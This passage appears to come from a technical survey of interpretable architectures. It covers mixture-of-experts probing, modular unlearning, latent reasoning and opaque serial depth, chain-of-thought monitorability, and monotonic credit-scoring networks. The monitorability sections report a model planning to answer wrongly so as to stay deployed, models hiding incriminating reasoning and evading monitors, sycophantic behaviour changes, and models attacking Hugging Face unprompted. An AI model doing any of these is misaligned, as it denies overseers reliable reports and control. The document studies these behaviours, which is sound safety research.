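where E₁(x) is the output of the first expert and g₁ is its weight. A small component called the router multiplies x by a table of numbers to get one score per expert. It keeps the highest few scores, turns them into weights that add up to 1, and gives every other expert a weight of zero, so the layer never has to run those experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps two, the first gets e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the second gets 0.27.

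The model can therefore store many more parameters without doing more work per token. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared small language models that did nearly the same amount of computation per token. A dense model with 104 million parameters reached a loss of 2.45, while a mixture of experts with 364 million reached 2.22. By the rough conversion in the opening section, the dense model would need about seven times as much training compute to reach the same loss. The main drawback is that a computer has to hold all the experts in memory even though each token uses only a few.

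### Whether neurons inside experts are easier to read

An expert that processes only some of the text has fewer features to represent, so its neurons should need less superposition. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this on six dense models and six mixtures of experts, using 58 concepts such as whether a token is a noun, part of a fraction in a formula, or part of a loop in code.

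For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. They then trained a probe on only those neurons, with k ranging from 1 to 64. The probe should work well with k = 1 if a concept has its own neuron, and should need a larger k if the concept is spread over many neurons.

In the mixtures of experts, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64. Dense models did much worse with one neuron, and using more neurons only partly closed the gap. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture of experts, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, still beat comparable dense models but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

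The method favours mixtures of experts, however. Herbst and colleagues trained probes on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of a mixture of experts, then reported the best result for each concept. Multiplying layers by experts gives the number of attempts:

| Model | Share of experts active | Attempts per concept |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 |
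| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 |

The sparser models had more chances to produce a high-scoring probe, which could explain some of the trend. Each expert's probe also used only the tokens routed to that expert. Herbst and colleagues started with 5,000 tokens per concept. If Qwen3's router spread them evenly, each expert would get about 310, of which about 80 would be left for testing. With thousands of tests this small, a few probes will score well by luck.

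The router can also raise the probe's score. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are nouns, a probe that always answers "noun" gets an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of nouns that the probe finds with the share of its "noun" answers that are right. A fairer comparison would divide each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as there are experts and allow the same number of attempts. Even a perfect score would show only that some neuron separates nouns from the other tokens in the sample, and that neuron might also respond to unrelated things.

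### What a whole expert does

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert, such as "closing brackets in LaTeX", based on the passages in which the expert made its largest contributions to the residual stream. Another run of the model used the label to pick out the expert's passages from a mixed set, and most labels scored above 0.8. A further test of 30 experts indicated that the labels describe something the experts do. A language model wrote sentences to fit each label, and the researchers checked them. On sentences written for its own label, an expert was usually among the eight that did most to promote the expected word. The router left it out about 80% of the time when the sentences were written to fit other experts.

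The labels don't describe everything the experts do. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested labels made by the same method on ordinary passages that reached each expert, instead of only those with its strongest contributions. The average score was 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 0.31 for OLMoE. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because half the passages in the first test belonged to the expert and only 15% did in the second. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67 in the first test and 0.26 in the second, so the labels in the second test did only modestly better than that strategy.

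Lasy and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They sorted the descriptions of all these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features would fall into one group. On average they fell into about 11, compared with nearly 17 if assigned at random. One expert handled herbs and spices as well as instructions to a C++ compiler. So experts have some coherence, but most cover many unrelated subjects.

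This result depends on sparse autoencoders and shares their weaknesses, but other work supports it. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed to texts on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. The top 6% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of text on the same subject, but by only 15–24% between subjects. Neurons that mattered for just one subject were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects. Someone who inspected each expert as a single unit would miss these differences among its neurons.

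### Why an expert's boundary need not match a concept

The router is trained to improve predictions, and dividing the work into subjects a person would recognize may not be the best way to do that. Lasy and colleagues apply the logic of superposition to experts instead of neurons. Compiler instructions and spices almost never appear together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Anatomy and disease often appear together, so they would interfere more if they shared an expert.

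Load balancing can also keep experts from specializing by topic. Developers usually add a loss that encourages the router to use all experts about equally, since otherwise a few may get most of the tokens while the rest learn little. If a small batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread the medical tokens over all the experts to balance the load, which prevents any one of them from becoming the medical expert. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves for a simplified case that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever the tokens' vectors have in common.

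Wang and colleagues also showed that, because the router only multiplies and adds, tokens with similar vectors must get similar experts. But tokens with very different vectors can share experts too. In the deeper layers of some models, prompts on unrelated subjects used nearly the same experts. The researchers conclude that explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining the vectors that enter the layer, a problem that dense models already have.

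### Experts designed to be readable

If ordinary experts are too broad, a model can use many more, smaller ones. Monet, which Gao and colleagues describe in their survey of intrinsic designs, builds hundreds of thousands of small experts by combining parts from shorter lists. Two lists of 500 parts, for example, would give 250,000 pairs. With so many experts, it is hard to stop some from going unused, and small experts aren't always readable. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes experts that are about as small as they can be, each writing along a single direction, and only 15% of them specialized in one recognizable category, such as time or geography.

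*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model designed so that fewer neurons are active inside each expert. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and its router favors the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons. Counting those neurons would require running every expert, which routing is meant to avoid, so the router estimates the number. It treats the sums entering an expert's neurons as draws from a bell curve, whose mean and spread it can calculate from the expert's weights with little computation. About half the neurons will be active if the mean is zero, and about 16% if it is one standard deviation below zero.

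Yang and colleagues began with chess, where the board position gives a correct answer to compare with. In ordinary transformers trained on game records, they scored how well the best single neuron identified each property of the board. A model with a very wide feed-forward block scored 0.53, while a sparse autoencoder attached to a narrower model scored 0.45 with about the same total number of parameters. They designed MoE-X to provide that width without the computation. On chess and ordinary text, it performed about as well as dense models, and it predicted better than GPT-2, a model from 2019.

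A dense model is too easy a comparison, though, because a developer who can use experts could choose an ordinary mixture of experts, which is much better for the same computation. Mankash and colleagues compared their readable design with both. It has 768 experts in each layer, and the router picks 38. Every expert reads the whole vector of 768 numbers, but each expert in a layer can write to only one number, different from all the others'. A language model described each number from passages where that number was high, then tested the description on new passages. The readability score is adjusted for descriptions so vague that they also fit other numbers.

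| Model | Loss | Readability of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| One output number per expert | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The readable design matches the dense model with about a quarter less compute, but by the rough conversion it needs about 5.5 times as much compute to match the ordinary mixture of experts. Part of that gap may come from size, because the ordinary mixture stores a third more parameters. Still, restricting where experts can write appears to remove most of the benefit of having them.

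Mankash and colleagues also found that the ordinary mixture of experts had the least readable output of the three. They studied what the layer adds to the residual stream, whereas Herbst and colleagues studied neurons inside experts, so the two results may not conflict. An expert might have neurons that are easy to interpret and still write to the same dimensions of the residual stream as every other expert.

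Mankash and colleagues showed that their numbers can be useful for editing the model's predictions. They took seven numbers that were active after "A right angle is 90" and added their values to the model's activations on "A rectangle has four", which changed the predicted next word from "sides" to "degrees". However, the numbers are separated only within one layer's output, and attention and later layers can mix them again.

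### Separating the streams and the heads

Most sparse designs leave attention unchanged. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) restricts it in a model with 29 million parameters by splitting the residual stream in two. Attention writes only to a token stream, which starts as the vectors of the input tokens, and feed-forward blocks write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. Both kinds of block can use the sum of the two streams in their computations, but the content that attention copies between positions comes only from the token stream.

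Kerce and Fox also limit how the model's six attention heads share information. In an ordinary transformer, a table of weights can combine any number from one head with any number from another. In the strictest version of their design, each head keeps its own section of the vector and never mixes it with the others. They recommend a milder version, in which a head can pass on its section only as a whole, multiplied by one weight for each receiving head. A six-by-six table then contains all the mixing at that step, so a person has 36 weights to read instead of about 266,000.

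| Restriction | Loss | Increase | Rough compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads mix freely | 2.42 | – | 1 |
| One weight per pair of heads | 2.48 | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| Separate heads in attention only | 2.50 | 3.3% | 1.9 |
| Separate heads in attention and feed-forward blocks | 2.62 | 8% | 4.7 |

All four versions have two streams, so the table doesn't show how much the split itself raises the loss. In another experiment, with a larger vocabulary and less training, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or 3.5%. If the two increases simply combine, the multiple relative to an ordinary transformer is about three for the recommended version and about nine for the strictest. These estimates may be too high because separate heads need only a sixth of the weights in each restricted table, which makes the strictest version smaller and reduces its computation per token. Kerce and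 Fox didn't test whether enlarging it would close the gap.

The separate attention heads showed signs of clearer roles. One useful job for a head is to connect a pronoun to the person it refers to. With separate heads, one head attended most strongly to the right word in 48% of cases, while several heads in the unrestricted model each did so in 25–30%. Freezing the token stream, so that it always held the original token vectors, did not raise the loss any further. Attention then copies information only from the input tokens, which makes it much easier to tell what a head has moved.

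A different test is less convincing. Kerce and Fox made attention up to 16 times sharper after training, so that each head looked at almost a single token. The models still worked, which they took as evidence of discrete, step-by-step algorithms. But the unrestricted model's loss rose by 20%, between the 16% of the recommended version and the 27% of the one with separate attention heads, so the robustness didn't come from the design. The training text was also unusually orderly teaching material for schoolchildren, and Kerce and Fox acknowledge that the design may reduce performance more with larger models and messier text.

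The boundaries in this design follow the parts of a transformer, but what goes inside them is learned in training. An inspector can therefore know that a number came from attention, or from head four, without knowing what it means.

### Training a capability into a chosen module

Developers can make the boundary between parts of a network match a human category by controlling which data trains each part. During training, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, which is called the weight's gradient, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that blocks some of these adjustments depending on the data. If training on biology texts adjusts only one group of neurons, much of the model's knowledge of biology should end up there, and a developer can later remove it by setting those neurons to zero.

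In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with some neurons and attention heads reserved for biology. They updated only these reserved parts on biology texts, and switched them off on some of the other texts so that the model learned to work without them. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, so the model needed about 1.06 times as much compute to reach the same level.

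The removal was hard to reverse. Restoring the knowledge to its normal level took 92 million tokens of further training on biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. A model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. They added four small modules to each feed-forward block of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The label on each piece of training text, rather than a learned router, determines which module runs and learns from it. A company could then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone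 else.

The usual way to get this result is filtering, which means training a separate model for each group of users and leaving the unwanted subjects out of its data. For five combinations of subjects, the modular method performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. When half of the training text had no labels, it removed subjects better than filtering did. Roland and colleagues measured this by how far through training an ordinary model reached the same loss on a removed subject, which was 60% for the modular model and 85% for filtering, where lower is better. They think that once a module has begun to specialize, it also picks up most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

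In tests on children's stories, the modular model performed on general text like an ordinary model trained with 94% of the compute, or 88% in a version of the test with up to 20 modules. It would therefore need about 1.06 or 1.14 times the compute to match an ordinary model. The four modules in the 800-million-parameter model also increase its stored parameters by roughly a quarter. The method performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both removed subjects more thoroughly in larger models.

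These losses in capability are among the smallest of any design that changes how a language model trains, but the method also offers less to an inspector. It lets a developer make one kind of edit, removing a subject, and roughly predict the effect. It doesn't make the module readable, because training doesn't restrict how its neurons represent what they learn.

Removal is also incomplete. The 60% figure means the model still predicts text on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model partway through training, largely because general knowledge of language and science carries over. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

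## Reasoning in readable text or in hidden vectors

Modular designs can limit the knowledge a model contains, but they don't show how it reaches an answer. Today's leading models expose some of that process by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model could instead pass vectors from one step to the next, which might make its reasoning faster or better, but nobody could read it. Developers who keep the text give up whatever capability the vectors would add. Unlike most inspectable designs, written reasoning is already standard, because it also makes models much more capable.

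### Why models write their reasoning down

An ordinary transformer sends vectors through its layers once for each token it produces, so it can take only a limited number of steps per token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can take more steps by using text as a scratchpad. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then read both numbers back and add them.

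Some information bypasses the text, because attention gives later positions access to the vectors computed at earlier ones. But each layer takes input only from the layers below it, so this information moves only upward through the layers. It can return to the first layer only as a written token. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. According to the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, standard architectures can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without it.

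People can read a model's written reasoning because models first learn to predict human writing, which is easier if they use words in their ordinary senses. Models tend to keep those senses when they later learn to reason. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* takes this argument from researchers at Google DeepMind and uses it to decide which parts of a computation count as readable. Nothing similar ties the numbers in a vector to meanings that people know.

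### What a vector can carry

A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a token. A model can't use all of that space, since tiny changes to a vector usually make no difference to the computation that follows. But even a small fraction of it would be far more than a token can carry.

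Suppose a model gives a 55% chance that the next step in a puzzle is B and a 45% chance that it is C. If it writes "B", the text doesn't show that C was nearly as likely, whereas a vector can keep both options. This can reduce the number of steps needed. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 result that checking whether a path connects two points in a network takes a number of vector steps proportional to the network's size, but a number of written steps proportional to its square. Ignoring constant factors, a network of 100 points would take 100 vector steps instead of 10,000 written ones.

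Reasoning in vectors is also easier to train in one respect. A token choice jumps from one option to another, so a training program can't calculate how a slight change in one step would affect the next. If the steps pass vectors instead, the program can adjust all the steps together. Redwood Research warns that this kind of training is especially likely to make a model hard to monitor, because it can change what the vectors represent without regard to any meaning a person would recognize.

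Hidden reasoning also has a commercial attraction. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, points out that it would make a model harder for rivals to copy by training on its outputs, because part of the reasoning would not appear in them.

### Feeding the hidden state back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. An ordinary model uses its last hidden state to pick a token, and that token's vector becomes the next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. After several such steps, the model goes back to text and writes its answer.

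Hao and colleagues found that one of these vectors could represent several possible next steps at once. Suppose A leads to B and C. B leads only to D, which is a dead end, while C leads to E and then to the goal, F. A model that writes out its reasoning may go from A to B to D before it turns back. Coconut can represent B and C together, then D and E, and then reach F.

Coconut outperformed written reasoning on certain logic problems that require a lot of search, with a better balance between accuracy and efficiency. Keeping several options open helps most on such problems, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning in general. Two years later, the paper on looped transformers was still aimed at closing the gap between the two kinds of reasoning.

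Several later methods use written reasoning to train models that reason in hidden vectors. CODI trains a model so that one of its hidden states matches the hidden state of a model that has written out its reasoning. SIM-CoT, which *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studies alongside CODI, adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector back into the written step it replaces. The decoder may not fully restore readability, because it is a second network and, like a sparse autoencoder, could leave out something the model uses.

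Other methods, including the one in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), refine a set of vectors together instead of producing them one at a time. Someone inspecting such a model therefore cannot assume that the first vector holds the first reasoning step.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, still write tokens but do more hidden computation on each one by passing its vector through the same layers several times. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a well-known example with 3.5 billion parameters, as a proof of concept for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It learned to use the loops without special examples of reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn improved on reasoning tests with up to 50 loops, which gave it as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters.

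Each loop adds the delay of another pass through the layers, and the model must store separate attention data for every loop. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a newer model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice. Compared with an ordinary 44-layer model, it stores half as many layer weights but does about the same computation and needs the same memory for attention. Its developers found that a third loop could improve the model further, but not by enough to justify the extra computation.

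Kahn writes that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. This is hard to reconcile with Raschka's account that looping mainly saves memory. The best support for a saving in compute is Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design in which a router sets how many loops each token gets. At equal training compute, the looped model was worse than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size but often better at larger sizes, though several results were very close at the largest compute budget.

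Newer models use far fewer loops than Huginn. ByteDance's Ouro uses four. Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, uses two and is the largest looped model published so far, according to an AI-written summary of the research in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post. If a few loops remain the best choice for large models, looped models will still have to write out much of their reasoning on long problems.

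### How much reasoning can stay hidden

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that information can pass through without becoming readable text. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research estimates it as

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

where d is the length of the vectors, n is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. Take an invented model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Hidden reasoning multiplies this figure:

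| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes its reasoning | 5,160 |
| Runs all 60 layers twice for each token | 10,320 |
| Feeds back 100 vectors before it answers | 516,000 |

No open model that writes its reasoning has a depth above 17,000. Developers can calculate the depth before training, so it could help them decide what to build. The depth doesn't measure how accurate the written reasoning is.

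The measure became important in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. According to the September post, this is mostly reassuring, since 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

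The post also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who worries that OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. Even doubling them may matter. The post cites experiments in which the length of task a model could complete without written reasoning doubled when the number of layers rose by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers could complete tasks about six times as long. But the researchers were not confident in the exact figure, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

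### The monitorability tax

Developers of ordinary transformers also influence how much reasoning appears in the text. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can solve more of a problem before it writes anything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment on what developers give up to keep more of that reasoning in the text.

Monitorability here means how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full account of the work, use the formula

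score = share of cheating detected × share of honest work cleared

with cheating replaced by whatever property is being tested. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25. The researchers assembled 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

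To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. The researchers ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons, and compared the monitorability of models with equal average scores on three capability tests.

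A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation per answer. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A model with 10 billion parameters that writes 30,000 tokens performs about 6 × 10¹⁴, three times as many.

OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the capability that a developer gives up by choosing the smaller model. If the developer gives the larger model the same extra computation to reason for longer, it will score slightly higher than the smaller model but be much harder to monitor.

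A developer pays for the extra computation with every answer. The smaller model is cheaper to train, but its longer reasoning may keep users waiting, a delay OpenAI did not take into account. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend in monitorability. The capability tests resembled the training problems, so the trade-off may differ for unfamiliar work.

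### When the text leaves out the reason

A readable chain of thought may not be faithful. The model computes every token in its hidden layers, and reinforcement learning can reward a good answer whether or not the text fully describes how the model reached it. A consideration that takes only a few layers to process can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

Guan and colleagues test for this by running a model on the same task with and without an added piece of information. If the information changes how often the model behaves in a certain way, the chain of thought should contain some evidence of that effect. In one test, they added a warning to a cybersecurity question that the model would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge. In one run, the model planned in its chain of thought to give a wrong answer. In another, it gave a wrong answer, but its chain of thought showed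 no sign of a plan. A single case like the second could be an honest mistake, so the researchers compare many runs.

OpenAI found that its models were very monitorable on most of these evaluations but much less so on Scruples, where monitorability was very low. Scruples tests whether a monitor can tell when a model changes its behaviour to please the user, so someone who relied on the text would miss much of this behaviour. Asking the model follow-up questions generally improved monitorability, and most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought rather than the model's reply.

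Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need a complete record of a model's reasoning, only enough to detect the behaviour in question. Monitoring works best for misbehaviour that requires long planning, because an ordinary transformer has to write some of the plan down. It works less well for anything a model can compute in a single pass, and newer models can compute more in one pass.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' lack of control over this text as a safeguard. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had reported that the model had more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI later reported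 that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Looping is at most part of the explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without text, but so does a lower training loss (expressed as perplexity). Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. If so, keeping an ordinary transformer would slow the decline in monitorability but not stop it.

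The UK AI Security Institute has seen the same trend in its pre-release tests of several developers' models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### What developers have promised

Researchers from competing companies agreed early on that readable reasoning was worth protecting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Its 41 authors included Pachocki and others at OpenAI, and researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised developers to count the harm to monitoring as "a significant con" of hidden-reasoning designs, at least until other interpretation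 methods provide as much insight.

Neither document prohibits such designs. OpenAI describes preserving monitorability as "a core goal" of its research and monitors all use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment. Its models still produce a long chain of thought before they answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But because monitorability is a research goal, the company could still adopt an architecture that makes the text less useful if the performance gain is large enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Kahn quotes, wrote that if the report about Astra was true, the company appeared to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

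Kahn also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network on what the industry could lose. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Wildeford notes that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Outsiders can't easily compare the companies, because each discloses different things. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the text helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four. In December, the blogger draganover wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing how to move beyond monitoring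 the chain of thought.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for firmer commitments. They would report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and let outside experts verify the figures. They would regularly test whether models can reason or communicate without leaving evidence in the text. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, including what evidence they would need before deciding that a new architecture was safe to monitor.

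## Credit-scoring networks that must give reasons

US lenders must tell people why they were refused credit, so they have less freedom than AI companies to decide how much of a model's reasoning to keep readable. This requirement gave credit-scoring companies a commercial reason to build inspectable networks. Their usual method guarantees that increasing a given input can only raise the score or only lower it, but leaves the neurons unreadable.

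### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and since 1977 an amendment has also entitled applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a statement of reasons must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

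The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets this duty in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders can decide how to select the reasons. One accepted method is to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who barely passed.

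A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", even if the applicant can't see what residence has to do with repaying a loan. The lender therefore has to know which inputs lowered the score, but it can meet the duty to give reasons without a model that is inspectable by design.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that the duty to give reasons also applies to lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons. The law firm Cooley concluded in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that using such a model may itself break the law. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew the circular, its clearest statement of what the duty means for opaque models, along with dozens of other documents listed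 in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the statute still imposes the duty and contains no exception for complex models. The bureau also changed its lending rules in July 2026, but PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* does not list the statement of reasons among the subjects of the changes.

### A score that moves in one direction

Lenders have long used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. The reasons for a score are easy to find with a method called points below maximum. For each input, the lender multiplies the weight by the gap between the best possible value and the applicant's value. The inputs that lose the applicant the most points become the reasons.

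In a neural network, an input acts through many hidden neurons and its effect depends on the other inputs, so it might raise one applicant's score and lower another's. The credit bureau Equifax tried to solve this problem with NeuroDecision, a neural network it introduced to customers in March 2018 and patented that December (Equifax, 2018). NeuroDecision has a monotonicity constraint, so each input can push the score in only one direction. Analysts choose the direction from the data before training. For example, a larger overdue amount should never improve a score.

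Equifax's *Explainable AI in practice* (2020) describes the method as eliminating negative paths. A path leads from an input through the network to the score, and its sign is the sign of the product of its weights. If every path from an input is positive, and no neuron's output falls when its weighted sum rises, raising the input cannot lower the score.

Here is an invented network with two inputs, payment record and unused credit, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

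first neuron = ReLU(payments + unused − 1)

second neuron = ReLU(2 × payments + unused)

score = 500 + 150 × first neuron + 50 × second neuron

All four paths are positive, and the best possible score is 800. Suppose the lender requires 700 and refuses two applicants:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unused credit | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score | 550 | 570 |
| Score with a perfect payment record | 640 (+90) | 720 (+150) |
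| Score with all credit unused | 650 (+100) | 650 (+80) |

A was refused mainly because of unused credit, and B mainly because of the payment record. Both have the same payment record, but improving it would help B more, because the first neuron responds only when the two inputs add up to more than 1. Logistic regression would subtract the same number of points from both for their payment records.

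Suppose training without the constraint had produced a first neuron that computes ReLU(payments − unused). The path from unused credit through this neuron is negative. Applicant A would score 580. Raising A's unused credit from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the score to 560, while raising it to 1 would bring the score to 590. The lender could still name unused credit as a reason, but if A responded by paying off a little debt, A's score would fall.

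The constraint amounts to a proof in the sense of the opening section, because it covers every possible applicant. Checking it only requires looking at the signs of the weights, whereas proving an image classifier robust can take a solver hours. But the hidden neurons are unlabeled, and a real NeuroDecision model may have 30 or more inputs, so nobody can follow the whole calculation as they could with a short scorecard.

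### What Equifax reports about accuracy

Equifax's own results suggest that the constraint reduces predictive performance only slightly. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) compared NeuroDecision with XGBoost on 45,000 customers of a European lender. XGBoost is a popular program for building boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The unconstrained XGBoost model had a Gini coefficient of 0.424 and NeuroDecision 0.421, although XGBoost used 80 inputs and NeuroDecision only 30.

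The Gini coefficient is a rescaled version of the AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The two Gini figures correspond to AUCs of 0.712 and about 0.711, a difference of 0.2%.

McBurnett and colleagues, who all worked at Equifax, write that unconstrained neural networks fit the development data better than NeuroDecision but did worse on later loans in every comparison. They argue that the constraint prevents a network from learning noise. In one unconstrained network for car loans, a larger overdue amount raised the score. They attribute this to overlap between the inputs. When two inputs carry much of the same information, a network can give one of them the wrong sign and make up for it with the other.

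A test on real loans from the Spanish bank Sabadell gives a less flattering comparison. Equifax ran it under the supervision of the Bank of Spain, and Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports how much each model improved on logistic regression for later loans:

| Model | Improvement |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.5% |
| XGBoost with monotonicity constraint | 2.6% |
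| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest (another tree method) | 1.3% |

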